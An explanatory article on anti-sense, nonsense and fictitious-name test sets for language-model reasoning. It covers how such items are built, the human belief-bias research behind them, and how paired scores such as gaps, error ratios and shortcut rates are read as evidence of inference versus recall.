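# Anti-sense and nonsense test sets for language-model reasoning

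## What the test sets are and what they are meant to find out

Anti-sense and nonsense test sets are collections of reasoning problems that researchers use to find out how a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text, arrives at its answers. Both kinds keep the logical structure of ordinary problems but change the content. An anti-sense set swaps names or relations so that the content contradicts common knowledge. A nonsense set replaces the familiar terms with invented words, random strings or bare symbols. The model's accuracy should stay the same if it infers from structure alone, and should change if it relies on what it remembers about the words.

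One example is a short inference about the sizes of countries. In every version, the task is to assume the premises are true and work out what follows.

| Version | Premises | Question | Answer from the premises | Answer from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Russia is larger than France. France is larger than Malta. | Is Russia larger than Malta? | Yes | Yes |
| Anti-sense | Malta is larger than France. France is larger than Russia. | Is Malta larger than Russia? | Yes | No |
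| Nonsense | Qrv is larger than dax. Dax is larger than wib. | Is qrv larger than wib? | Yes | None |
| Fictitious | Velmark is larger than Ostrenia. Ostrenia is larger than San Corvo. | Is Velmark larger than San Corvo? | Yes | None |

The right answer is yes each time, because if A is larger than B and B is larger than C, then A is larger than C, whatever the three things are. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, make the same point with a single step, since "X is bigger than Y" implies "Y is smaller than X" for any X and Y. One test item gives the premise that puddles are bigger than seas. The model must choose between "seas are bigger than puddles", which is true, and "seas are smaller than puddles", which follows from the premise.

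The fictitious version is similar to the nonsense one, but its invented names still look like names of countries. A reader who has never heard of Velmark can assume that it has borders and a capital. Fictitious names are therefore practical for longer texts, where random strings would soon become unreadable. For example, *MemoReason* (2026), a set of questions about documents, includes factual documents and fictitious variants. The variants replace people, places, numbers and dates under rules that keep each document coherent.

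### Two explanations for a right answer

A model that answers "yes" to the question about Russia and Malta may have derived the answer from the two premises. It may instead have retrieved a memorised association, a link between words or facts learned in training, without using the premises. Both processes lead to "yes", so the sensible version cannot show which one the model used.

The same ambiguity affects real benchmarks. Yu and Zhou (2026), in *Caliper*, discuss CLadder, a widely used set of yes/no questions about cause and effect from 2023, on which GPT-4 scored 62% and the much weaker LLaMA 44%. Perhaps the larger model was better at causal inference. Or perhaps it had simply absorbed stronger associations between words such as "smoking" and "cancer", and these did the work. Every question in the ordinary set contains both a causal structure and its everyday wording, so the score fits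 either account. Yu and Zhou therefore rename smoking as X₁ and cancer as X₂ and leave the rest of the question alone. Write q for the original question, T(q) for the renamed one and R for a reasoner that consults only the causal structure, the probabilities and what the question asks. Then

R(q) = R(T(q))

for every question. A model whose answers change under the renaming is not that reasoner, at least not on those questions. (Why it falls short is a further matter, since a model might reason from the premises and still lose track of odd symbols.)

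In their pure forms, the two hypotheses predict different scores. Suppose a yes/no test in which memory gives the right answer to every sensible item and the wrong answer to every anti-sense item. A model that only derives its answers would be equally accurate on all versions. A model that only retrieves them would score 100% on the sensible items, 0% on the anti-sense items and about 50% on the nonsense items, where it could only guess. The nonsense items therefore show how a model performs without help from memory, and the anti-sense items show how it performs when memory gives the wrong answer.

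Some anti-sense items do this less strongly than others. *From Causal Parrots to Causal Prophets* (Shrestha, Malberg and Groh, 2025) replaces the effect in a causal claim with an unrelated noun, so that smoking affects ice cream sales instead of lung cancer. *CRAwDAD* (2025) includes a CLadder example in which "ear shape affects lung tar deposits". These links are implausible, but few people have a firm belief about ear shape and tar for the premise to contradict, as they do about Malta and Russia. A model that relied on memory might recall nothing useful, in which case the item would behave more like a nonsense item than an anti-sense one.

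The "parrots" in the title of Shrestha and colleagues' paper come from a 2023 argument by Zečević and colleagues that language models recite causal statements from their training data without inferring anything from them. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, describe the underlying distinction as one between causal knowledge and causal reasoning. Early tests of everyday causality mixed the two, because a model could answer a question about rain and wet streets just by knowing that rain makes streets wet.

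### Where the associations come from

A model acquires its associations in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the first stage, pre-training, as one in which developers feed a model billions or trillions of examples of text and other material, and the model picks up a broad base of information. Most of what a model has stored about Malta or cigarettes would come from this stage. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a more specific collection, such as a few thousand questions of one type with their answers.

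A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes out before it answers. Users can ask for one in the prompt, and the best-known way is to add "Let's think step by step" to the question. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to write a long chain of thought by default. Writing out steps can affect whether a model derives its answer or retrieves it, because a model that must answer at once cannot work through the premises in writing. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, found that the believability of a conclusion had much less effect on models that wrote out their steps. Results from models that answer immediately therefore may not hold for reasoning models, which need to be tested separately.

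### Two senses of out-of-distribution

Papers often describe anti-sense and nonsense items as "out-of-distribution", meaning unlike the model's training data. The term is ambiguous because it can mean unlike the pre-training text or unlike the fine-tuning examples.

A survey of the field, *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), gives the idea a formal basis. Let x be an input, such as a question, and y the correct output. A body of data then has a distribution p(x, y), which factors into p(x), how often each kind of question occurs, and p(y|x), the rule that connects questions to answers:

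p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x)

Two datasets can differ in p(x), the distribution of inputs, in p(y|x), the distribution of outputs given an input, or in both. Renaming is meant to change p(x) while keeping p(y|x), the task itself, fixed, which statisticians call a covariate shift. The survey also classifies shifts by the stages between which they occur, separating a shift from pre-training to test from a shift between fine-tuning examples and test.

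An item can be novel in one sense and familiar in the other. Clarke and colleagues created 9,866 fresh CLadder questions and gave them to four models that had probably never seen the benchmark. The models scored between 52% and 64%, where guessing gives about 50%. After fine-tuning on only 2,000 questions with answers, all four exceeded 80%. They improved partly because the program that generates the questions leaves patterns in them. Many questions about the effect of a treatment list two probabilities first, and a model can find the answer by comparing them and checking whether the question asks about an increase or a decrease, whatever the variables are called. So a question stating that "zory affects gwet" might contain words that appear nowhere in the pre-training text and still be answerable with a shortcut that the model learned in fine-tuning.

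A model can also answer logic problems by association. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), a controlled comparison of learning methods, suggests that a model trained on sentences of the form "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" may come to expect "All X include Z" from the pattern of the words. That expectation is correct, but the same habit produces errors when "some" replaces "all". Because the association is with the form of the sentence rather than its subject, changing only the nouns would not expose it.

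The other sense is difficult too, because few people outside the developing companies can inspect the pre-training text. The 2022 survey classified 619 experiments and found many in which researchers only assumed that the test differed from the training data, mostly where the supposed difference was between pre-training and test. Once a test set is online, newer models can train on it, and even its invented words may become familiar to them. CLadder has circulated in many public copies since 2023, and Clarke and colleagues think many newer models have probably trained on it.

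### The content effect in people

Psychologists studied how belief interferes with logic long before language models existed. A content effect is a change in accuracy caused by a problem's subject matter when its logical form stays the same. The classic demonstration is *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983). A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion that together relate three categories. It is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are, regardless of whether the conclusion is actually true.

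One pair of premises from the study shows that whether an argument is valid is separate from whether people believe its conclusion. The premises are that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive. It follows that some cigarettes, namely the inexpensive ones, are not addictive, which most people disbelieve. People do believe that some addictive things are not cigarettes, but this does not follow from the same premises. The premises could still be true if expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things, and then this second conclusion would be false.

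In the first experiment, 24 students at Plymouth Polytechnic each judged four such arguments, with the premises embedded in short prose passages. The researchers told them to treat the information as true and to answer "yes" only if the conclusion necessarily followed. Two further experiments, with 64 and 32 students, tested other explanations. In some conditions the researchers removed the surrounding prose, and in the last experiment they put more emphasis on the meaning of logical necessity. The table gives the percentage of conclusions that the students accepted.

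| Argument | Correct response | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | Accept | 92 | 86 | 91 |
| Valid, unbelievable | Accept | 46 | 62 | 53 |
| Invalid, believable | Reject | 92 | 66 | 67 |
| Invalid, unbelievable | Reject | 8 | 13 | 6 |

In the first experiment, students accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions as often as valid ones. They were right 92% of the time when belief and logic agreed, but only 27% of the time when the two conflicted. The later figures are less extreme, but the bias persisted even under the stricter instructions.

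These students relied on both logic and prior belief. When the conclusion was unbelievable, validity made a large difference (in the first experiment, they accepted 46% of valid conclusions and 8% of invalid ones). When it was believable, validity made less difference or none. According to Newstead, Pollard and colleagues in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, two explanations of this asymmetry have dominated later work. One is that people accept conclusions they agree with and examine the logic only when a conclusion seems false. The other is that they misunderstand what "necessarily follows" means. Evans and colleagues had raised both possibilities, and noted that a believable but invalid conclusion does not contradict its premises, so people may feel justified in relying on their beliefs.

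In the second experiment, three of the four groups of students had to explain their answers or think aloud. Of the 29 students in those groups who accepted the valid but unbelievable conclusion, 24 mentioned both premises, compared with one of the 19 who rejected it. It looks as if those who accepted the conclusion derived their answer from the premises and those who rejected it retrieved theirs from memory, though Evans and colleagues cautioned that some explanations may have been rationalisations.

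Lampinen and colleagues gave language models newly written problems of this type and found that the models, like people, judged more accurately when belief supported the logical answer. A content effect therefore doesn't prove that a system cannot reason, since people who show the effect can plainly reason to some extent.

### Names for the versions

Papers use different terms for these items. Psychologists call conclusions believable or unbelievable. Lampinen and colleagues call their items consistent with belief, belief-violating or nonsense, and Shrestha and colleagues use commonsensical, anti-commonsensical and nonsensical. Other papers use "counter-commonsense". *DecompSR* (2025), a dataset of spatial puzzles, calls its invented vocabulary "nonsense" in one place and "nonce" in another. The label "fictional" is especially easy to misread. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (2022)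 applies "fictional ontology" to statements such as "Every vumpus is a numpus", which are nonsense in the sense used in the table of countries above, whereas the fictitious documents in *MemoReason* contain plausible names.

From here on, the four names in that table apply whatever a given paper calls its versions. Four more terms go with them:

- Obfuscation is a consistent renaming of the terms of a problem that leaves its formal structure and its solutions unchanged. Yu and Zhou's X₁ and X₂ are an example.
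- A conflict item is one on which the remembered or believable answer differs from the answer that follows from the premises. The question about Malta is a conflict item. So is the invalid argument about addictive things, even though its conclusion is perfectly sensible.
- A paired gap is the difference in accuracy between two versions of the same items. A model that gets 90% of the sensible versions right and 70% of the anti-sense versions has a paired gap of 20 percentage points.
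- The content effect keeps its meaning from psychology, but some papers also turn it into a number with a formula of their own. In a 2026 competition on syllogisms that *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes, the organisers scored systems on 960 arguments and rewarded a low content effect together with high accuracy.

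## How the test sets are built

Researchers use much the same procedure to turn a sensible item into an anti-sense or nonsense one, whether by hand or with a program. An example of a sensible item is "Dogs are mammals. Mammals are warm-blooded. Are dogs warm-blooded?"

1. Write a template that separates the form of the item from its content. Here it is "A are B. B are C. Are A C?"
2. Mark each slot by type. A and B take kinds of thing, and C takes a property.
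3. Choose a one-to-one replacement, so that each term gets one new term and no two terms get the same one.
4. Apply the replacement everywhere, including the question and any answer options.
5. Recompute the answer from the new premises.
6. Check that the finished item still reads as English and still has one right answer.

The answer is still yes if we substitute three invented words from *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*: "Gruds are abmes. Abmes are rony. Are gruds rony?"

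Larger projects automate the early steps. Zhou, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *RICA*, a test of everyday inference, wrote their templates in formal logic. One of them is

Rel(A, B, r) → Comp(Prop(A, m), Prop(B, m))

In the template, if A stands in relation r to B, then A has more (or less) of the property m than B. A program filled in r and m from sources such as ConceptNet and ATOMIC, two databases of everyday knowledge. For example, with "lawyer" for r and knowledge of the law for m, the rule is that if A is B's lawyer, A knows more about the law than B. Last, A and B were given invented names such as "prindag" and "fluberg". Eleven templates produced about 43,000 rules and, with rewordings, 257,000 sentences.

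The rules for choosing a replacement can be detailed. *What Do Multilingual Self-Supervised Speech Encoders Know About Sentence Meaning?* (2026), a study of systems that process speech, swaps one real name for another of the same type. The new name must replace every mention of the old one, must not already occur in the sentence, and must match the gender of any pronoun that refers to the person. *SynthWorlds* (2025), which renames the entities in a large database of facts, also shifts the dates, because a president who took office on 20 January 2009 is easy to identify even with a new name.

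Step 5 is easy to forget because the answer often stays the same. In the anti-sense item about countries, Malta and Russia changed places in both the premises and the question, so the answer was still yes. If they had changed places only in the premises, the question would have been "Is Russia larger than Malta?" and the answer would have been no. Both versions are conflict items, but they need different answer keys. *MemoReason* therefore analyses questions whose answers change with the names separately from those whose answers stay the same.

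A program can work out the answer key for complicated items. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) generates conversations in which facts arrive one at a time and a later fact can overturn an earlier conclusion. After each new fact, its program traces the links between the stated facts and returns "yes", "no" or "unknown".

The last step usually requires human judgment. In *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (2018), Trichelair, Emami and colleagues swapped names in the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 problems that each ask what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. One problem begins "Sam broke both his ankles and he's walking with crutches". An automatic swap has Sam breaking his crutches and walking with ankles, which is absurd and changes the reasoning needed to resolve the pronoun. Three native speakers therefore judged every swap, and the researchers kept only the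 131 that all three accepted.

Zhou and colleagues also gave a sample of their items to 20 people, whose majority answers were right 91.7% of the time. Language models of the time, such as BERT and GPT-2, scored about 50% without further training, about what guessing would give. The human score suggests that the items had clear answers despite the models' poor results.

### When renaming leaves the answer alone

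Premises P entail a conclusion C if C is true under every interpretation of the words that makes all of P true. Logicians write this as P ⊨ C. A renaming f preserves entailment if

P ⊨ C exactly when f(P) ⊨ f(C)

Suppose that some reading of the new words makes the renamed premises f(P) true and the renamed conclusion f(C) false. If each old word takes the meaning of its replacement, then P is true and C is false. Any counterexample to the renamed argument is therefore also a counterexample to the original, so if the original is valid, the renamed argument is too. The same reasoning works in the other direction, provided that each new word replaces only one old word. The renaming must also leave logical words such as "all", "some" and "not" unchanged.

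The condition fails if two terms receive the same replacement. For example, Russia is larger than Nauru, but this does not follow from the premises "Russia is larger than France" and "Malta is larger than Nauru". Replacing both France and Malta with "dax" makes the argument valid, because the premises become "Qrv is larger than dax" and "Dax is larger than wib", which together imply that qrv is larger than wib.

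Merging can also destroy information that a question depends on. In *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026) studied hiding names for privacy, which uses the same techniques. Models scored clearly better when the replacements kept people and places distinct, such as with a numbered label for each one, than when a single "redacted" marker replaced them all.

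The formal condition covers only what is in the text. The item about dogs is safe to rename because both of its premises are written down. Suppose that the second premise is missing:

- Sensible: "Dogs are mammals. Are dogs warm-blooded?"
- Nonsense: "Gruds are abmes. Are gruds rony?"

Most readers answer yes to the first question because they combine the premise P with a fact they already know, that mammals are warm-blooded. To answer yes to the second, renamed question, they would need to know that abmes are rony, which nobody has told them. The correct answer is now "cannot tell". If the answer key still has "yes", a model that gives this answer loses the point, and the researcher may take its lower score as evidence that it had relied on memory.

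There are two ways around this. One is to put every necessary rule in the text, as researchers did in the controlled study that the gruds example comes from. They replaced all the nouns, adjectives and verbs in a set of facts about animals and objects, and made sure that every fact needed for a test question appeared in at least one document. They also chose wrong answers that were true of something else in the documents, so a model could not pick the right answer just because its words looked familiar.

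The other way is to keep the words needed to express the unstated rule. Zhou and colleagues did this because they wanted to test common sense. In one of their items, a prindag is lighter than a fluberg, and the task is to say whether the prindag should float more or less than the fluberg. A model can still use what it has learned about weight and floating. If "lighter" and "float" were also replaced with nonsense, the item would have no answer.

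### What replaces the names

The table applies five kinds of replacement to the item about dogs.

| Replacement | Premises | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange within the item | Mammals are dogs. Dogs are warm-blooded. | Mammals are warm-blooded. |
| Implausible import | Teapots are mammals. Mammals are warm-blooded. | Teapots are warm-blooded. |
| Pseudo-words | Gruds are abmes. Abmes are rony. | Gruds are rony. |
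| Random characters | Xq7v are k9zt. K9zt are w3pj. | Xq7v are w3pj. |
| Letters | A are B. B are C. | A are C. |

An exchange adds no new vocabulary, so strange words cannot cause a fall in accuracy. However, it does not always produce a conflict item. In the first row, one premise is false but the conclusion is true, so a model could answer correctly from memory.

The switched Winograd sentences avoid this difficulty because background knowledge about the names in them is mostly irrelevant. In one sentence, Emma does not pass the ball to Janie "although she saw that she was open". The first "she" is Emma, but it becomes Janie when the names are switched, so a system that reasons from the situation should change its answer. Trichelair and colleagues defined the consistency score as the percentage of answers that changed.

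Under one of two scoring methods, the smallest GPT-2 model had an accuracy of 54% both before and after the names were exchanged, but its consistency, the share of its answers that changed, was only 27%. On the other 73% of sentences it chose the same name both times, so it had to be wrong once. Its accuracy stayed the same because the gains and losses happened to cancel out. Under the other method, the largest GPT-2 model tested did better, with an accuracy of 68% before the exchange and 62% after it, and a consistency of 63%.

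An import brings something into a test item from outside it. *CLadder*, a set of causal questions, uses imports to create its anti-sense stories. According to *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025), a program either replaces the effect with an attribute such as freckles or foot size, or replaces the cause with something irrelevant such as having a brother. One resulting premise is "Playing card games has a direct effect on diabetes and lifespan". Imports let researchers make a premise as implausible as they like, but the new word adds its own associations.

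Pseudo-words are invented words that look as though they could belong to the language. Cohn and Blackwell (2026), in *QSTRBench*, a test of reasoning about space and time, made theirs with a Markov chain, a program that picks each letter at random according to the letters before it, based on three-letter sequences in *Pride and Prejudice*. They kept only seven-letter words at least two edits away from every word in an English dictionary, where an edit inserts, deletes or changes one letter. Sadhu and colleagues used separate statistics for the beginnings, middles and ends of words. They also discarded real words and words with unpronounceable runs of consonants, and could choose the ending so that an invented noun looked like a noun.

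Nonsense words can still carry hints of meaning. Cohn and Blackwell's list includes "asharge", "mustide" and "delizzy", which are fairly harmless, but also "influed", which looks like a past-tense verb although it stands for a relation between two regions.

Zhou and colleagues describe the names in their test items as random strings of 3 to 12 characters, though the examples they print are easy to pronounce. To test whether the strings themselves confused the models, they replaced the strings with ordinary personal names in 4,800 items about social situations. Accuracy hardly changed. This is weaker evidence that the strings caused no confusion than it seems, because the models already scored close to chance on these hand-edited items, so strange names could not have lowered accuracy much.

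Random characters, such as "Xj92Lp" for London in one of Deußer and colleagues' conditions, carry the least meaning. They can be hard for a model to process because it reads text in chunks that suit ordinary words, which is partly why the makers of the gruds kept their words to four or five letters. But random strings can be less of an obstacle than misleading words. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a reasoning model that recognised a well-known block-stacking puzzle when its terms were random strings, and translated them back. The model showed no sign of recognising the puzzle when the terms were meaningful but unrelated words.

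Models are trained on many logic exercises that use letters in place of words, and this familiarity may help them follow the form of an argument. Letters can also have conventional roles. In writing about causation, X is usually the cause and Y the effect, so an item that follows this convention may reveal part of its structure.

### Names and relations

The nonsense item about countries replaced the names but kept "larger than". Replacing that phrase too would give "Qrv glims dax. Dax glims wib. Does qrv glim wib?" The answer is yes if "glims" means "is larger than", and no if it means "is the mother of".

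Renaming a relation removes more information than renaming an entity. An inference about Malta works the same way for any other country, so changing the name doesn't affect it. But an inference that uses "larger than" is valid only because the relation is transitive, and a nonsense word like "glims" doesn't convey that. To make the inference valid again, the researcher has to state the rule that if x glims y and y glims z, then x glims z.

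Cohn and Blackwell change the names of relations but keep their definitions in the prompt. RCC-8, one of the formal systems in their test, has eight relations between regions, including disconnected, equal, and touching only at the boundary. A typical question asks which relations are possible between x and z if x is disconnected from y and y is disconnected from z. In the nonsense version, "asharge" replaces the name for "disconnected", but the prompt still defines the relation as holding when two regions are disconnected and their boundaries do not meet. An anti-sense version swaps the standard names, so the label for "equal" comes with the definition of "touching".

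They gave all these versions to o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from late 2024. Its accuracy on RCC-8 changed little when the prompt used nonsense names with written definitions. When the standard names were swapped, it scored 80%, so it could evidently follow a definition that contradicted a label's usual meaning. But it also scored 81% with the standard names and no definitions. It must have learned a good deal about RCC-8 in training, so its score on the ordinary version could not show whether it used the definitions.

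Cohn and Blackwell point out that the definitions might also help a model recognise the system, because their wording resembles the published literature. To remove both clues, one version used nonsense names and replaced the definitions with small text diagrams, such as XXBBYY for two regions that partly overlap. Accuracy fell to 53%. Diagrams with the standard names had lowered o1's accuracy on RCC-8 only slightly, so the fall is consistent with o1 no longer recognising the system and having to work it out. But o1 may also have always been bad at reading the diagrams, with the standard names making up for it.

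Older models had more trouble with the renaming itself. In an earlier study by the same researchers, *Can Large Language Models Reason about the Region Connection Calculus?* (2024), all the models scored lower when the relations had unfamiliar names.

### Hypothetical and anti-factual premises

*ACCORD* (Roewer-Després, Feng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of counterfactual. A hypothetical counterfactual changes the situation but remains plausible in the ordinary world. For example, a bird flies over a bridge, and the question is what would have happened if it had hit the bridge. An anti-factual one is implausible in the ordinary world, as in "If cats were vegetarians, cats would love cabbages."

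A model can answer many hypothetical questions from memory because, for example, text about birds hitting things is common. An anti-sense set of mostly hypotheticals would therefore be a weak test of reasoning.

*ACCORD* generates anti-factual items from CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. One question is "Where is the first place someone leaving the planet ends up?", and the expected answer is outer space. The program adds a short chain of suppositions for every option. For outer space, the chain is that outer space is part of a watch and the watch appears near the planet. For another option, "pay debts", the chain is that "pay debts" is part of a forest and the forest does not appear near the planet. Every option has a chain, so a model cannot simply pick the one the text mentions.

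The program then moves the word "not". If only the watch is near the planet, the suppositions support outer space, the remembered answer. If only the forest is near the planet, they support "pay debts". Both versions contain the same bizarre objects and the same number of steps, so strangeness alone cannot explain a difference in results. The two versions match more closely than most pairs of sensible and anti-sense items do.

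The program finds implausible objects by looking for pairs that ConceptNet does not link, but a missing link may only mean that nobody has recorded a true fact. Roewer-Després and colleagues reduce this risk with a probabilistic method. They do not control how implausible each premise is, so "a fish is a type of mammal" would count the same as "a fish is a type of rock".

GPT-4o and two open models from 2024 were tested on problems with one to five suppositions per option. All three did markedly better when the suppositions supported the remembered answer. Accuracy fell in both versions as the chains grew longer, but in the anti-factual version it soon dropped below chance. Guessing alone would not produce so low a score, so the models were probably biased toward the remembered answer.

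The items deliberately leave some rules unstated because they are meant to test common sense. The reader has to supply the rule that if a watch is near the planet, so are its parts. To exclude the other options, the reader also needs the rule that if a forest is not near the planet, neither are its parts. Both rules are reasonable for watches and forests, but they are less obvious when the "part" is outer space or "pay debts". Roewer-Després and colleagues did not have people check the items. They argue that the formal construction guarantees quality and that people would find the longer chains hard anyway.

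Writing the items by hand avoids such stilted premises. In *Can NLP Models Correctly Reason Over Contexts that Break the Common Assumptions?*, Varshney, Parmar and colleagues (2023) wrote pairs of contexts around 153 everyday assumptions, such as that people like their soup hot. In one context John likes tomato soup only when it is hot, and in the other only when it is cold. The question is whether he will like soup that has stood in the open for an hour. People were right on 99% of a sample of the ordinary contexts and 96% of a sample of the unusual ones. Flan-T5-xxl, the best model on the unusual contexts, was right on 89% of the ordinary contexts and 71% of the unusual ones.

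The sentences are much more natural than *ACCORD*'s, but no formal rule guarantees the answers. In one item, a gym has a high membership fee and therefore no restrictions on entry, and the question is whether Jim may bring his dog. The expected answer is yes. A model may answer no because it relies on the usual assumption that gyms don't allow dogs, or because it takes "entry" to mean entry for members.

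## How scores are turned into a conclusion about reasoning

Most real systems probably fall between the two pure hypotheses, deriving some answers from the premises and retrieving others from memory. A simple recall-or-infer model illustrates what scores such a mixture would produce, though language models may not work this way.

On a yes/no question, suppose that a system infers the right answer from the premises with probability r. Otherwise it gives the answer it remembers, and if it remembers nothing relevant, it guesses. Its expected accuracy is then:

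- 1 on sensible items, because memory gives the right answer whenever inference fails
- r on conflict items, because memory gives the wrong answer whenever inference fails
- r + (1 − r)/2 on nonsense items, because half of the guesses are right

With r = 0.6, the scores are 100%, 60% and 80%. A researcher can also calculate r from the scores. A score of 60% on conflict items gives an r of 0.6, and so does a score of 80% on nonsense items, since 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. If the two estimates differ by more than chance would explain, the model does not describe the system.

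Memory does not have to be perfect. Suppose it is right on only 90% of sensible items and wrong on 90% of conflict items. With r = 0.6, the scores become 96% and 64%, and the nonsense score stays at 80%. That is still exactly halfway between the other two, as it would be for any reliability of memory. (With four answer options instead of two, guessing succeeds less often, and the nonsense score would be 70%.)

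Under the model, the nonsense score cannot be lower than the conflict score unless memory is wrong more often than right on sensible items. Suppose a system scores 95% on sensible items, 85% on conflict items and 70% on nonsense items. The first two scores imply that r is 0.8 and that the nonsense score should be 90%, but the actual nonsense score implies that r is only 0.4. Most likely, the invented words make inference harder, for example because the system confuses the strings with one another. The loss of memory would then account for only 5 of the 25 points between the sensible and nonsense scores, and trouble with the words for the other 20.

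A nonsense score well below 50% is also impossible under the model, because guessing alone would score higher. Such a score might mean that the system consistently misreads the question or that the answer key is wrong, for example because it still lists "yes" after the renaming has removed a necessary fact.

### Anti-sense items and conflict items

Nonsense scores can also fall below anti-sense scores because many of the anti-sense items are not conflict items: their strange content does not make the remembered answer wrong. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each combination of validity and plausibility. The last column of the table shows the model, with r = 0.6, applied to a system that judges whether each argument is valid and whose memory leads it to accept believable conclusions and reject unbelievable ones.

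| Argument | Valid? | Believable conclusion? | Conflict item? | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cats are animals. Luna is a cat. So Luna is an animal. | Yes | Yes | No | 100% |
| All birds can swim. Eagles are birds. So eagles can swim. | Yes | No | Yes | 60% |
| All dogs have fur. Some pets have fur. So some pets are dogs. | No | Yes | Yes | 60% |
| All rocks are soft. All clouds are soft. So rocks are clouds. | No | No | No | 100% |

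The argument about rocks and clouds is as absurd as any anti-sense item, but a system that rejects it for being absurd gets the right answer. If a test has equal numbers of all four kinds of argument, this system scores 80% on both the believable and the unbelievable ones, even though it takes 40% of its answers from memory. Sorting the same answers by conflict shows a gap of 40 points.

Exchanging two terms can remove a conflict between belief and logic. *Memory, reasoning, and categorization*, an article on parallels between theories of memory and reasoning, prints the invalid argument about addictive things next to a version with "cigarettes" and "addictive things" exchanged throughout. The exchanged version concludes that some cigarettes are not addictive. People often accept the original but usually, and correctly, reject the exchanged version. Here the anti-sense version is easier for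 anyone who relies on belief.

The effect on a whole test set depends on the share of conflict items, c. If memory gives the right answer to all the other items, the predicted accuracy is cr + (1 − c). With r = 0.6 and conflict in a quarter of the anti-sense items, the anti-sense score is 90%, higher than the nonsense score of 80%. Researchers therefore need to record both labels for every item.

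Psychologists have built the distinction into a test for individuals. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* describes a procedure in which each person judges four pairs of syllogisms. Each pair has a conflict item, on which logic and belief disagree, and an item on which they agree. A response counts as biased only if the person gets the conflict item wrong and the other item right, because somebody who gets both wrong may simply be bad at that kind of syllogism.

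### Gap, error ratio and shortcut rate

Write A for accuracy on the sensible version of a set of items and B for accuracy on a changed version of the same items, both as fractions. Three measures compare the versions:

- The paired gap is A − B.
- The error ratio is (1 − B)/(1 − A), the factor by which the share of wrong answers grows.
- The shortcut rate is the share of wrong answers on the changed version that reproduce the original fact.

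*MemoReason* reports all three next to the accuracy on its fictitious documents, because a single number would be misleading. Hypothetical results on a yes/no test show why.

| System | Sensible version | Nonsense version | Paired gap | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 98% | 96% | 2 points | 2.00 |
| Q | 52% | 50% | 2 points | 1.04 |
| R | 80% | 70% | 10 points | 1.50 |

P and Q have the same small gap, P because it answers nearly everything correctly in both versions, and Q because it does little more than guess in both. The error ratio does not resolve this, because it makes Q look the most robust of the three and P the least. P's ratio is still informative, because it shows that the renaming doubled a small number of errors, which is easy to miss from the gap alone. But neither the gap nor the ratio means much without the accuracy on the changed version.

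The shortcut rate is the share of a model's wrong answers that match the real document instead of the fictitious variant, and it is used as direct evidence of retrieval. Suppose a real document dates a treaty to 1949 and the variant dates it to 1957. If the model answers "1949" to a question about the variant, it has probably recalled the real date. If it answers "1958", it has made some other mistake. A model with 40 wrong answers, two of which match the real document, has a shortcut rate of 5%.

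The shortcut rate is only informative for questions with many possible answers. On a yes/no conflict item, the only wrong answer is the remembered one, so the rate is 100% by construction. A low rate does not rule out an influence of memory, because familiar names might help a model find the relevant sentence or keep two people apart. Removing those names would then cause errors unrelated to the original answer. *MemoReason* therefore distinguishes between a general benefit of familiar content and the hypothesis that models skip the reasoning and recall a stored answer, which it calls the strong parametric shortcut hypothesis.

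The way researchers average the rate also affects the result. In a check that kept the real names and changed only numbers and dates, *MemoReason* computed the rate for each question and then averaged over all questions, counting a question as zero if the model never got it wrong. With this method, a model that fails on one question in ten, always by repeating the original fact, would get a rate of 10%, even though every one of its errors was a shortcut. Low averages from accurate models are therefore weaker evidence against shortcuts than they appear.

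### Why the versions must match

All three measures depend on the two versions differing only in content. Suppose a researcher collects the sensible and nonsense questions separately, and a system answers 90% of one-step questions and 60% of three-step questions correctly, whether or not the words make sense. If 80 of the 100 sensible questions need one step and the rest need three, the system scores 84% on them. If only 40 of the 100 nonsense questions need one step, it scores 72% on those, a 12-point gap caused entirely by the number of steps.

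*MemoReason* criticizes CofCA, a 2024 set of multi-step questions about altered passages, for using different passages and questions in its factual and altered parts. A difference in difficulty could therefore explain the whole gap in scores between the two parts.

Matching also makes the result more precise. Take 100 matched items, of which a system gets 73 right in both versions, 12 only in the sensible version, 2 only in the nonsense version and 13 in neither. Its accuracy is 85% on the sensible version and 75% on the nonsense one. The gap of 10 points comes entirely from the items that changed, 12 losses minus 2 gains. If b is the number of losses, c the number of gains and n the number of items, the standard error of the gap is approximately

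√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

which here is √13/100, or 3.6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so it runs from 3 to 17 points. With two unrelated sets of 100 questions and the same two scores, the interval would run from about −1 to 21, and the researcher could not rule out that the words made no difference.

The losses and gains are worth reporting separately. *MemoReason* calculates a forward flip rate, the share of correct answers on the original version that become wrong after the renaming, and a mirror flip rate, the share of correct answers on the renamed version whose originals were wrong. In the example, the forward rate is 12/85, or 14%, and the mirror rate is 2/75, or 3%. If both rates were high and similar, the accuracy gap would be close to zero even though the renaming had changed many of the system's answers. Exchanging the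 names in the Winograd sentences had this effect on the smallest GPT-2 model.

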